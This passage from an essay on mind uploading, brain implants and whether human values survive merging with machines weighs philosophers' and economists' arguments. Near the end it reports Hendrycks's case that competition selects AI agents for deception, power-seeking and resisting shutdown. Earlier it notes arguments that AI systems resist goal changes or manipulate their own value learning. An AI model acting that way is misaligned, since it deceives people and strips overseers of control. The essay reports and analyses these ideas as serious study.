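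The survey then asked respondents to suppose that scientists had perfectly preserved an animal's brain and mapped its structure in detail. Respondents estimated the chance that someone could, in theory, build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40 per cent if the only recordings of brain activity came from other members of the species, and 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded from the animal itself. The median was 41 per cent on an easier question, whether a preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some memories. But those answers clustered near 75 per cent and near 10 per cent, so few respondents gave an estimate close to the median.

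The median neuroscientist surveyed saw a 50% chance of an emulated worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, with a 10% chance of a human by 2075. Kurzweil expects people to have merged fully with AI by 2045, the same year by which the median neuroscientist saw even odds of an emulated worm.

Only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the conference group replied, so the sample may be unrepresentative. The invitation did not mention emulation, however, so uploading enthusiasts were less likely to respond in disproportionate numbers. More seriously, nobody has experience of forecasting a technology a century away, and the dates depend heavily on how much AI will speed up the research. It is hard to tell what the respondents assumed about that.

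### Would the biological part be too slow?

AI systems improve from month to month, but human brains do not. Suppose a woman works with an AI system through an excellent implant. The system drafts a plan in seconds, and she needs ten minutes to understand it. A year later, its successor drafts a better plan in less time, but she still needs ten minutes. A higher-bandwidth connection would help only a little, because her nerve cells would fire no faster. She must either hold the system back by following every step or delegate her thinking to it, just as she would without the implant.

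Results from speech implants support part of this objection. In 2023 two research groups reported 62 and 78 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong when the vocabulary was large or the speech fast. The man with ALS averages 56. Decoders have become far more accurate since then, but the people using them have not become faster, and the upper limit, normal speech, is less than three times his present rate. Kurzweil's own figures also support the objection, because in them the machine part soon becomes far larger than the biological one. Under these conditions people could still merge with machines, but they would have little reason to expect that merging would let them keep up.

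AI could speed up neuroscience as well, and it already has. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm connectome and costs about $100 in recent work on zebrafish, largely because microscopes became faster and AI took over most of the tracing. At $100 each, the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, so the price must fall about another thousandfold before a whole human connectome costs as much as a very large scientific project. That is conceivable, since the cost has already fallen by a factor of 165, but human neurons are larger and more intricate than those of a fish larva.

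This reply is more convincing for uploading than for implants. Dead brain tissue can be preserved, and a thousand microscopes can scan it in parallel. Implants have to be tested in living people, and no amount of intelligence would let a surgeon learn in a week whether electrodes will still work after two years. Uploading would also remove the bottleneck, because a computer could run an emulated brain faster than nerve cells allow. But AI able to solve the remaining problems of brain emulation would probably also outperform people at most other intellectual work. Uploads would then arrive after the machines they were supposed to keep pace with, and people would already have decided how much to leave to those machines.

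### What companies say they want

Neuralink describes its current work in medical terms. The Debrief's *Neuralink's First Human Trials Mark One Year of Control Through Telepathy* quotes the phrase "mission of restoring autonomy" from a company blog post. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, says Neuralink's long-term vision is a general platform for connecting human cognition and AI.

Merge Labs' hiring page gives its mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience", using interfaces that connect to neurons through molecules instead of electrodes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, invested in the company's first funding round. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* predicts that brain-computer interfaces will give "anyone" a natural way to interact with AI, and that AI will speed up the research. OpenAI sells the AI that these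 customers would use, so it has a commercial interest in the forecast. These statements don't show that healthy people want an implant, but they do show that investors have more than a medical market in mind.

### What the public says

Some patients clearly want such implants. Once the man with ALS could start his without a researcher present, he used it on 364 of the next 397 days, and he preferred it to every other method he had.

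Healthy people are much less keen. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked a representative sample of 10,260 American adults about brain chip implants that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13 per cent thought widespread use would be good for society, 56 per cent thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. One in five said they would want such an implant themselves. Far more, 77 per cent, favoured using implants to help paralysed people move. Pew did not ask about uploading, which is a much more drastic step than getting an implant because present methods begin by destroying the brain.

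These answers are five years old, predate Neuralink's first operation, and concern a device that nobody could buy. Someone who turns down a hypothetical implant may think differently once half their colleagues have a real one, as the invented son did at eighteen. Even a majority against implants would not rule out a divided humanity, because one in five is already twice the share of the population that Bernal thought would be enough to divide it.

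### UNESCO's attempt to set limits

In November 2025 the 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which Smedley (2025) calls the first global framework of its kind. Smedley also notes that investment in neurotechnology grew by 700 per cent between 2014 and 2021.

The Recommendation supports medical uses of neurotechnology and urges caution about most others. It rejects any pressure to use the technology, whether open or implicit. Employers may introduce it only after consulting their workers, who must be free to refuse or withdraw. Healthy children should not receive it to improve their performance. The Recommendation is less strict about enhancement in adults, but asks governments to ensure that their rules do not worsen inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity.

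If the invented family's country had followed this guidance, the daughter would still have had her implant after the stroke, and the son could still have freely chosen one for himself. But the grandchildren could not have had the device from infancy, and the firms that preferred applicants with an implant would have been exerting the kind of implicit pressure that the Recommendation condemns.

The guidance is not binding, however. Global Issues' *Mind over machine* (2025) explains that it offers principles on which states can base their own policies. A state that saw an economic advantage in enhanced workers could ignore it. The guidance also covers only data that reveal mental states and technology that interacts with the nervous system. It would not protect a man who, without an implant, let an AI agent on his phone make all the same decisions for him.

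## Would people who merged keep their identity and values?

Someone considering a merger or an upload might fear that they won't survive it, or that they will survive but stop caring about what they care about now. Philosophers have written much more about survival, but whether the human heritage lasts depends mainly on what the survivors care about.

### Replacing a brain one per cent at a time

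The philosopher David Chalmers makes the best-known case that people could survive. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a man called Dave whose doctors replace one per cent of his brain with a silicon circuit that responds to every input exactly as the old tissue did. They do the same every month, and after 100 months he has no biological brain left. Chalmers then argues from two premises:

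1. After each operation, Dave is the same person as he was just before it.
2. If that holds for every operation, the Dave with a silicon brain is the same person as the original Dave.

The second premise is hard to deny, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say in which month Dave died. Chalmers can then split that month's operation into smaller ones, down to single neurons. People lose neurons in ordinary life, and nobody thinks losing one kills them.

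The argument also assumes that Dave stays conscious. Because the new parts work just like the old ones, he would behave as he always had and say that he felt fine. If his consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or something smaller, would have ended it. If it faded, he would at some stage see only black and white but sincerely believe that he still saw colours. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. But someone who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious could accept the fading and say that Dave is wrong about his own mind. Nobody could prove them wrong by measurement because, as Chalmers admits, there is no "consciousness meter".

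Chalmers also sets out an opposing argument. Suppose a scanner copies Dave's brain without harming him. The man who was scanned still has Dave's house and friends, and the copy in the computer seems to be somebody new. If the copy is not Dave while the man is alive, it is hard to see how killing the man could make it Dave. Yet an upload that destroys the brain leaves the same copy behind. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive upload, but he would hesitate to try it. He would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative were an increasingly slow biological life.

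Other philosophers are divided on such cases. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent that the person dies. When a 2020 survey asked philosophers about uploading itself, 54 per cent said death and about 27 per cent said survival.

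### Parfit on what matters

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, thought that people worry too much about identity. He imagines surgeons dividing a man's brain and putting each half into a new body. Both people who wake up remember his life and share his character. They cannot both be him, because they are two people, and there is no good reason to say that he is one rather than the other. Yet the man has hardly suffered what people fear in death. If only one half had survived the operation, most people would say that he had lived, and the survival of the other half does not make his situation worse. Parfit concludes that nothing important depends on who is identical to whom.

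For Parfit, what matters is a set of psychological links, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, which he calls relation R. One person can stand in this relation to two later people. In *The unimportance of identity*, he holds that a person is distinct from their body and experiences, but that their existence just consists in these. On this view, someone who knew everything about Dave's body and mind after the hundredth operation would have nothing left to learn about whether he was "really" Dave. Parfit thought that believing identity is special and all-or-nothing makes people more depressed about ageing and death.

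Psychological links can be many or few, so Parfit's view treats survival as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. Those links include what a person cares about, so his view bears more directly on the loss of heritage than Chalmers's does. It also implies that a person can lose a great deal without dying at any particular moment.

### Doubts about survival

Susan Schneider, an American philosopher, doubts that people would survive at all. In *The Future of the Mind*, she imagines someone who adds a chip to improve their working memory, another years later to connect to the internet, and then more. She asks at what point the person would stop being themselves. In a quotation printed by Nautilus, she calls uploading "suicide". She tells Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* that chips may be the wrong material for consciousness, so people who bought an enhancement could be paying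 to end their own existence. She suspects that researchers will eventually be able to find out whether chips can support consciousness, and has proposed two tests.

Jonah Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that, even if chips can be conscious, a person could be moved into a computer only if people were abstract objects, like the text of a novel, which can exist in many copies at once. The leading theories of personal identity treat a person as a particular thing, more like a single printed book, which stays where it is when someone scans it.

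In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading: Just Say No!* (2011), Nicholas Agar, a critic of radical enhancement, treats uploading as a bet on whether uploads are conscious. Someone who uploads gains faster thinking and a longer life if they are, but dies if they are not. Agar expects medicine to offer long, healthy biological lives by the time uploading is available, so he considers the possible gain small compared with the possible loss.

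The bet is a good reason to refuse a scan that destroys the whole brain at once. It is a weaker reason to refuse Dave's hundred operations, because each one seems to carry so little of the risk. Chalmers also predicts that once people have friends and relatives who have uploaded gradually and behave as before, hardly anyone will believe that those who uploaded are dead. He may be right, but people would believe the same thing if Schneider were correct and the uploads felt nothing.

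### The same person with different values

Dave's values are safe in Chalmers's example because each circuit does exactly what the old tissue did. If Dave loved his daughter before the first operation, he will treat her the same way after the last. But people buy an enhancement because it does something their own brain does not, so the argument from perfect replacement does not cover enhancements.

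Chalmers thinks a person could survive enhancement, even a complete redesign of their mind, as long as the changes came one component at a time and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. If he is right, someone could survive every change and end up with none of their original values. Something similar happens in ordinary life when a man who was devout at twenty is an atheist at sixty. He is still the same man, and he still owes the money he borrowed at twenty. Values can also outlast the person who held them, as when a daughter keeps the feast days her dead mother loved.

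Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that the artificial part of an enhanced mind would eventually make the biological part superfluous. Kurzweil also expects the artificial part to predominate. Someone with such a mind might still have every neuron they were born with and correctly regard themselves as the same person, even if the artificial part no longer served their old values.

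### Why people might guard their values

A person who knew that an enhancement would change their values might refuse it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives a reason to expect this of any agent that plans ahead, and he applies it to AI systems. Such an agent judges possible futures by its present goals, and a future in which it pursued different goals would usually look worse. An agent that loves books would therefore resist a change that made it enjoy burning them. Omohundro allows for exceptions. For example, an agent might give itself a taste for revenge because enemies who knew about it would be less likely to attack.

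*Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, an essay from the web forum LessWrong, retells a story that makes the same point about a human being. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses it, even for a million dollars, because he is still a pacifist when he decides and does not want anyone to die.

People do not guard all their values this firmly. Many are unsure what they value most, and some want their values to change, like a short-tempered father who wishes he cared less about winning arguments. Couples have children even though they expect their priorities to change. Omohundro's argument gives people a reason to refuse a large change they foresee and dislike, but they may not notice a small or hidden one.

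A person can also interfere with how their values change. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows that an AI system built to learn its values from people can have a motive to manipulate the process, because some lessons would serve its current values better than others. A believer who feared that an implant would weaken his faith might likewise try to fix his values in advance by choosing a manufacturer whose engineers shared his faith, though this can also go wrong.

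### Sixty-nine upgrades

In the second part of the Gandhi story, someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent less reluctant to kill. He would still be a pacifist for all practical purposes, and he could save lives with the money, so he accepts. Then he gets the same offer again. The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and no more, but the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has already taken five. He minds murder slightly less, and he is willing to go five per cent further. Each Gandhi reasons the same way, until the last one is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

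With enhancements, small losses could add up within one life just as they can across generations. Suppose each upgrade keeps 99 per cent of the original values a person still has. After *n* upgrades, the share of original values left is 0.99 to the power *n*.

| Upgrades | Share of original values left | Time needed at one upgrade a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90 per cent | 10 months |
| 69 | 50 per cent | 5 years 9 months |
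| 230 | 10 per cent | 19 years 2 months |
| 459 | Just under 1 per cent | 38 years 3 months |

Someone who merged through monthly upgrades, each changing them by only one per cent, might approve each change as it came. If they started at thirty, they would still lose almost all of their original identity and values before seventy.

This person would survive the whole process on Parfit's account. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he calls a person strongly connected to a later self if they share at least half as many psychological links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. A chain of such connections is enough for psychological continuity. If other links faded as fast as values do in the table, the person would stop being strongly connected to the original after about 69 upgrades. But each version would still be strongly connected to its neighbours, so the chain would continue past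 upgrade 459.

The calculation assumes that each upgrade is equally likely to remove any surviving value. But real upgrades might keep changing the same minor preferences and leave the rest alone. If upgrades could affect only a fifth of a person's values, 90 per cent would remain after 69 upgrades, and at least 80 per cent would remain after any number of them.

It also assumes that lost values never return. But old friends, diaries and songs might revive some of what a person had stopped caring about. If people regained four per cent of their lost values between upgrades, the share of their original values they held would settle at about 80 per cent. If they regained one per cent, it would settle at about half. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) states a similar condition for whole populations. If some of those who value love and play, or some of their offspring, stop doing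 so, at least as many others must start, or those values will decline.

The calculation also treats all values as equally important, which they are not. A man who lost only his concern for the truth would keep nearly all his values, but nobody could trust what he said about the others. The one per cent figure is only an illustration, so the dates in the table are not a forecast.

### Breaking the chain

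Gandhi could protect himself by setting a limit before he takes the first pill. He could swear to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with orders to destroy them if he takes a sixth. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* calls such a limit a Schelling fence. The exact number is arbitrary, but once Gandhi has committed to it, he can no longer treat the sixth pill as just one more. He needs the friend because after five pills he will want to raise the limit.

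Another solution is to judge every upgrade by the standards of the original person. If she would accept a total loss of five per cent, her standards would allow five upgrades, which leave 95.1 per cent, but not a sixth, which would leave 94.1 per cent. This limit would apply even though, after five upgrades, she would see nothing wrong with another.

*Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) describes a man who tries to become more altruistic in a series of steps and ends up with absurd values. One reader of the post suggested that people use their present values to veto any change, taking into account all the later changes it would lead to. This rule would also block improvements. The reader pointed out that a committed racist would stay racist forever, because he would never accept a version of himself who wasn't. As a compromise, the reader proposed allowing only two or three steps at first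 and reviewing the limit later.

Another reader compared the original person to children who notice that adults care more about work than play and decide that growing up is a problem they must solve. The comparison shows that people should sometimes welcome a change they would have rejected beforehand. But children can learn roughly what to expect from their parents, who have already grown up, while the original person has no one to ask because nobody has been through 459 upgrades.

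Readers of Armstrong's post also discussed letting the original person argue with the final version, and approving the change only if she is persuaded. But a much cleverer mind might persuade her by manipulation, and she might be unable to tell this from sound argument. She could ask for more intelligence to judge the argument properly, but she would first need to know which ways of making her more intelligent were safe.

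Armstrong adds a test for groups of people. If people with very different values go through the same process and nearly all end up with one of a few sets of values, the process influenced the result more than their original values did. Suppose a Catholic nurse, a Confucian teacher and an atheist farmer buy implants from the same company, and thirty years later all three care about the same things. It would be at least as reasonable to suspect that the implants changed their values as to conclude, as some philosophers would, that all three had discovered the truth about morality.

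### Can anyone consent in advance?

Reflective endorsement depends on full information. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that nobody can have full information about some changes. Some experiences teach people what something is like when they could not have learned it any other way. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist named Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room, so she does not know what it is like to see red. Other experiences change what people most want. Paul is interested in experiences that do both, such as having a first child.

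In Paul's best-known example, you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have already done it, say life has never been better, and urge you to join them. You cannot imagine what their life is like. You also have to decide which preferences should count, your present ones or the ones you would have as a vampire, when you might find your present life dull. If your friends' tastes have changed, their happiness doesn't settle whether you should join them.

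She suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, instead of trying to predict how much they would enjoy it. That is an honest way to decide, but it does little to protect the human heritage, because a person could choose to merge out of curiosity without any reason to think that what they love would survive the merger.

Paul's critics reply that people can rely on evidence from others. If nine out of ten people like you were glad they had children, you have some reason to expect that you would be too, even if you cannot imagine it. This works fairly well for parenthood, but badly for an implant that acts on the brain's sense of satisfaction. If the implant made its users content with whatever it did to them, they would report being glad they got it even if it had changed them for the worse.

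A person could still give ordinary medical consent to a single memory implant. Patients agree to operations every day without knowing what the experience will be like, and the law requires only that they understand the main risks and alternatives. Reflective endorsement of a long series of upgrades requires much more.

### Evidence from deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation gives some idea of what an implant can do to personality. A surgeon places electrodes in the brain, and a device under the skin sends pulses through them. In Parkinson's disease the usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, which helps control movement but also connects to circuits for mood and motivation.

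Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, followed 29 patients before and after surgery for deep brain stimulation. The patients moved much better, but some said they no longer recognised themselves, and several had trouble in their marriages or at work. Pham and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, gave questionnaires to 40 patients before surgery and three months after stimulation began. The patients described themselves as less persistent than before, and relatives said they were less likely to think before acting. Their doctors had also reduced their medication, so stimulation may not explain the whole difference.

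The clearest example of a change in what someone cared about comes from a single patient. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) describe a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had never been very interested in music. After doctors began stimulating his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain, he developed a passion for the songs of Johnny Cash. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. Nobody had intended to change his taste in music, and he enjoyed the result.

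Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2021), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, searched more than 1,535 articles and found very few first-hand studies behind the many claims that stimulation alters personality or identity. They concluded that ethicists had been repeating one another's speculation. The existing studies are also hard to interpret, because Parkinson's disease and the drugs that treat it change people's moods and interests too. A patient who can suddenly walk and travel again may also quarrel with a spouse who had become a full-time carer, even if the stimulation hasn't changed his character.

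De Haan and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, interviewed 18 people who had received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some felt that it had brought back the person they were before the illness. Researchers mostly use such interviews and questionnaires to measure traits such as impulsiveness, and they seldom ask whether patients still love the same people or hold the same moral beliefs. Their studies show that an implant can sometimes alter what a person wants or enjoys, but they don't provide a rate to replace the invented one per cent.

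### Safety pacts

Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" as a way to undo a change that has gone wrong, though he mentions them only in a footnote as an idea worth exploring. Before altering yourself, you would give people you trust the power to reverse the alteration if they believe it has changed you in a way you would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could let a copy of itself made before the change reverse it within a set period.

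One hospital case came close to a safety pact. Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described, in a Dutch medical journal, a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Deep brain stimulation let him move but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. His doctors could find no setting that gave him movement without mania. They turned the device off, which left him bedridden but able to think clearly, and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it turned back on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

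The doctors could consult the unaffected man because turning the device off restored his earlier state of mind, and he had experienced both lives. Upgrades to a healthy mind would probably be harder to reverse. After ten years with an implant, a brain has come to depend on it, so switching it off would leave the person less able than they were before they received it. An upload could be restored exactly from an earlier copy, but the copy would lack any memories formed since it was made, and the later version might regard the restoration as its own death.

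The trusted person also has to notice the change. If a friend compares each version only with the last, she will approve each one per cent change, as Gandhi does in the thought experiment. She needs a record of the original's values and the authority to act on the total loss. A short reversal period makes this worse, because a change in values may take years to show. Bostrom warns that new capacities can combine in ways nobody can fully predict, and that ordinary growth and learning can also change a person's values.

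The trusted person cannot be sure of staying the same either. If she also has upgrades, her standards may drift along with her friend's. If she has none, she may be unable to follow an enhanced mind's reasons for its new values, and that mind now has a motive to mislead her. An earlier copy faces a similar problem, because it would wake in a world it did not understand if it stayed switched off until someone needed its opinion, but would change with experience if it kept running.

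Even a trusted person who understood everything might not know what she ought to do. Parfit imagines a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who plans to give the peasants the large estates he will one day inherit. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as no longer existing. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. She must either break her promise or overrule the man she now lives with, who remembers asking for that promise and says he was wrong.

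## Could competition remove human values against everyone's wishes?

A safety pact might preserve a person's values, but it doesn't help her compete with people whose values are different. For example, two uploads who both love music might run rival accounting firms. If one gives up music to work longer hours, she can cut her prices and win the other's clients. The other then has to give up music too or close her firm. Both would be happier if neither gave it up, but each risks losing her firm if she keeps it and her rival doesn't.

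Bostrom asked what would happen if a whole society faced this choice for a long time. He was concerned about what he calls eudaemonic agents, conscious beings that do some things for their own sake, such as joking, dancing, playing games, falling in love and raising children. He argues that nobody has good reason to be confident that competition won't eliminate them, though he does not predict that it will.

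### Why people can afford to enjoy themselves

Human desires evolved in past conditions and do not maximise reproduction in present ones, a mismatch Bostrom calls an evolutionary disequilibrium. Hardly any man donates to sperm banks whenever he can, though doing so would give him more descendants, and couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society stayed as they are, natural selection would slowly remove the mismatch, perhaps by giving people a strong wish for descendants or an instinctive dislike of contraception. Culture could remove it sooner; Bostrom cites a study of the Hutterites, a religious group that rejects birth control, in which the average woman had nine children.

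Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. It has done so for two centuries because people want few children and a child takes about fifteen years to mature. Neither limit would apply to uploads. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would already be an adult. If one upload and all its copies each made one copy a day, there would be more than a billion of them after thirty days. No economy could grow that fast, and a government that guaranteed every upload an income would soon go bankrupt. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until most uploads could barely pay for the computers they ran on.

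Under these conditions, a small advantage in productivity would matter a great deal, because uploads that earned a little more could afford more copies of themselves. The copies would keep whatever made the originals productive, including a willingness to do without music.

### Minds that delegate everything, and minds that only work

Bostrom describes two ways this could end badly. In one, uploads learn to separate their minds into modules and hire better modules from others. An upload that can hire an excellent arithmetic module doesn't need to do its own sums, and it might also hire modules to write its letters and run its personal life. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so competition pushes everyone towards the standard. Some uploads would go on doing their own thinking, but more efficient uploads would gradually outcompete them.

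Competition might produce a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom objects that nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth. He does not object to the inhabitants being machines, since he thinks a mind made of silicon could matter as much as one made of neurons.

In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humans evolved to enjoy friendship and play because these once helped them survive and reproduce. But in a future economy, the most successful minds might be those that spend all their time on dull, repetitive tasks that raise output by a tiny fraction.

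Bostrom admits that the outsourcing scenario could fail for a technical reason: a language module might work well only with the arithmetic module it developed alongside. The most efficient combination of modules might then be about the size and shape of a human mind. Nobody can test this on uploads, but AI offers a little evidence for the modular view. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's observation that a single AI "system" may consist of dozens of specialised models that start up for one task and then stop. But engineers designed those models to be separable, unlike the parts of an evolved brain.

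### Sotala and Hanson

Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* extends Bostrom's argument to human nature in general. It begins with a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman, who put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. The RNA no longer had to infect cells or make a protein coat, so the parts that served those purposes only slowed copying. After 74 generations, the strand had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220.

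Sotala thinks that human traits also depend on constraints. People have separate minds because nobody can connect two brains, and they keep most of their desires because nobody can edit desires. They raise children partly because they cannot copy adults. Technology could remove each of these constraints, and people who used it that way might outcompete those who did not. A being that lost one constraint might still be recognisably human, but Sotala expects that losing enough of them would leave something like Spiegelman's RNA.

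But the RNA only had to replicate, and Spiegelman supplied everything else. An economy has many niches, and some reward complicated minds. One reader of the essay pointed out that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction from the RNA. The experiment shows that evolution can strip away whatever an environment has stopped rewarding, but not whether a future economy would stop rewarding friendship.

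The economist Robin Hanson has a more favourable view of a society of uploads. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), most uploads are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. They work hard for wages close to the cost of running them, but they live in comfortable virtual surroundings without hunger or disease, and still make friends and fall in love. Hanson assumes that engineers will be able to copy brains long before they understand them well enough to redesign them, so his uploads remain human in character.

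Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disagrees. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he argues that fierce competition, combined with the ability to edit minds, would remove love, family, art and hobbies, because none of them is the most productive use of an upload's time. Hanson assumes that editing stays crude, so the most productive uploads would be hard-working people, who usually love somebody. Alexander assumes that editing becomes precise enough to keep the diligence and delete the love. Hanson may therefore be describing an early stage of the society that Alexander fears. Even at that stage, much human variety would be lost, because most uploads would descend from a few hundred people.

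### Two ways to be outcompeted

Suppose eudaemonic agents hold 99 per cent of all wealth and increase it by 2 per cent a year, while rivals who care only about growth hold 1 per cent and increase it by 3 per cent. With continuous growth, the two groups are equally rich after *t* years, where 99e^(0.02t) = e^(0.03t). Solving for *t* gives ln(99)/0.01, or about 460 years.

| Years from the start | Eudaemonic share of all wealth | Eudaemonic wealth compared with the start |
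| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 per cent | 1 times |
| 100 | 97 per cent | 7 times |
| 300 | 83 per cent | 400 times |
| 460 | 50 per cent | 9,900 times |
| 700 | 8 per cent | 1.2 million times |
| 920 | 1 per cent | 98 million times |

The eudaemonic agents never become poorer. When their share of all wealth falls to half, they are nearly 10,000 times as rich as when they started and could hold more feasts than ever. They are outcompeted only in the sense that others own a growing share of the world. Bostrom distinguishes this from the usual evolutionary outcome, in which the winners take what the losers have until the losers die out.

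He regards both outcomes as disasters. If the eudaemonic agents keep everything they own but their rivals settle the rest of the universe, the rivals use up matter and sunlight that could have supported lives worth living. Someone who only wants human ways of life to continue somewhere could accept the smaller share and would fear only extinction.

A small share may also be hard to defend. After 920 years the rivals would be 99 times as rich as the eudaemonic agents, and Bostrom doubts that the law would protect the eudaemonic agents' property for ever from neighbours so much stronger. The rivals could seize it openly or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Their motive to do so would also grow. By then their wealth would have multiplied nearly a trillion times, which is hard to imagine without new territory. Once no territory was left to claim, they could keep growing only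 by using what they had more efficiently or by taking from others.

How long this takes depends on the difference between the growth rates. A group that starts at 1 per cent and grows ten percentage points a year faster than the rest would draw level in 46 years. If the group consisted of uploads and doubled every week while everyone else stayed the same in number, it would become the majority in less than seven weeks.

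### Does keeping human values have to cost anything?

The eudaemonic agents in the example may be just as clever as their rivals. If both groups earn 3 per cent a year on their wealth and the eudaemonic agents spend 1 per cent of theirs each year on things they enjoy, their wealth will grow by 2 per cent a year and they will fall behind exactly as in the table. They could avoid this by saving as much as their rivals and enjoying themselves later.

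The researcher Carl Shulman applied this idea to space settlement by imagining two civilisations, Eudaimonians who want to fill the universe with happy lives and Locusts who want only to spread. Both send out probes that build copies of themselves at each new star. The Eudaimonians' probes also carry an instruction to start creating happy lives once there is nowhere left to go. Because the probes already need enormous databases for navigation and construction, the instruction might add only a billionth to the data and slow the journey by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light year behind, and accidents along the way would matter far more.

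The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has a limit. Even a tiny disadvantage would eventually be decisive in an endless race, but it need not be in this one, and afterwards the Eudaimonians could use what they had gained.

The argument works best for probes with fixed instructions. A reader of Shulman's post replied that waiting so long would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another doubted that settlers could stop fighting off attackers and begin to enjoy their gains. People would also lose more by waiting than the figures show. If the fishing town put off its feast days for 460 years to keep up with its rivals, everyone alive in the meantime would miss them, and the descendants might no longer know what they were waiting for.

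Shulman's case belongs to a more general argument that an agent's values could stop affecting how well it competes. Today a person who loves hard work has an advantage over one who loves leisure. But a sufficiently capable agent could pursue almost any ultimate goal by first doing whatever a ruthless competitor would do. An agent that values music and one that values power would then behave alike during the competition, so neither would have an advantage because of its values.

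The weakness of this argument is in how agents design their successors. An agent that wants its successors to love music must check every new version of itself and avoid risky redesigns. An agent that only wants powerful successors, whatever they love, can skip the checks and experiment more freely. During fast change, those checks might be the main disadvantage of having values at all. Values could last indefinitely if checking took little effort, as it would for exact copies, but if it took a lot, competition would favour agents that did not much care what their successors valued.

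Some activities that people enjoy might also help them compete. Animals and people use demanding displays to prove qualities that others cannot see directly. A peacock's tail shows that he is healthy enough to carry it, and a witty speech shows a quick mind. If future minds still needed such proof, competition might preserve humour and music.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that competition would preserve the kinds of display people enjoy. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, which uploads would not need in order to reproduce. Second, there may be easier ways to prove a quality. A bank, for example, would rather see a customer's accounts than his watch, and an auditor who could inspect an upload's mind directly would not need to judge it by its jokes. Third, some displays have little value in themselves, and competition might preserve only those. Among the Kwakiutl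 people of the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs held ceremonies at which they destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

The last of these objections is that less efficient agents might survive by forming alliances. A less efficient plant usually dies out when a more efficient one shares its niche, but plants cannot negotiate. Bostrom thinks advanced agents might be able to bind themselves to an alliance permanently, using technology that scans minds and controls motives. If a war for resources broke out, each side would need recruits, and some eudaemonic agents could demand lasting protection in return for joining. Those on the winning side would be safe afterwards because their allies could not break the agreement. Bostrom considers this a real possibility but a bad plan, since the war would waste lives and resources and might kill everyone.

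### Natural selection among AI systems

Competition could have similar effects without uploads. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will act on AI systems because they meet its three conditions: they differ from one another, developers copy features of existing systems into new ones, and some systems spread more widely than others.

Hendrycks describes how competition might remove human values. A company uses an AI agent to write advertisements and checks its work carefully. After a year without serious mistakes, the company stops checking, because checking is slow and its competitors have stopped. Later it gives the agent a budget and the power to hire staff. Some companies instruct their agents never to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. Agents of the second kind have more options, so they will sometimes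 earn more, and other companies will copy them. Over many rounds of copying, the most common agents would be those best at deceiving people, gaining power and avoiding being switched off. Hendrycks thinks many AI generations could pass in minutes, whereas a human generation takes decades.

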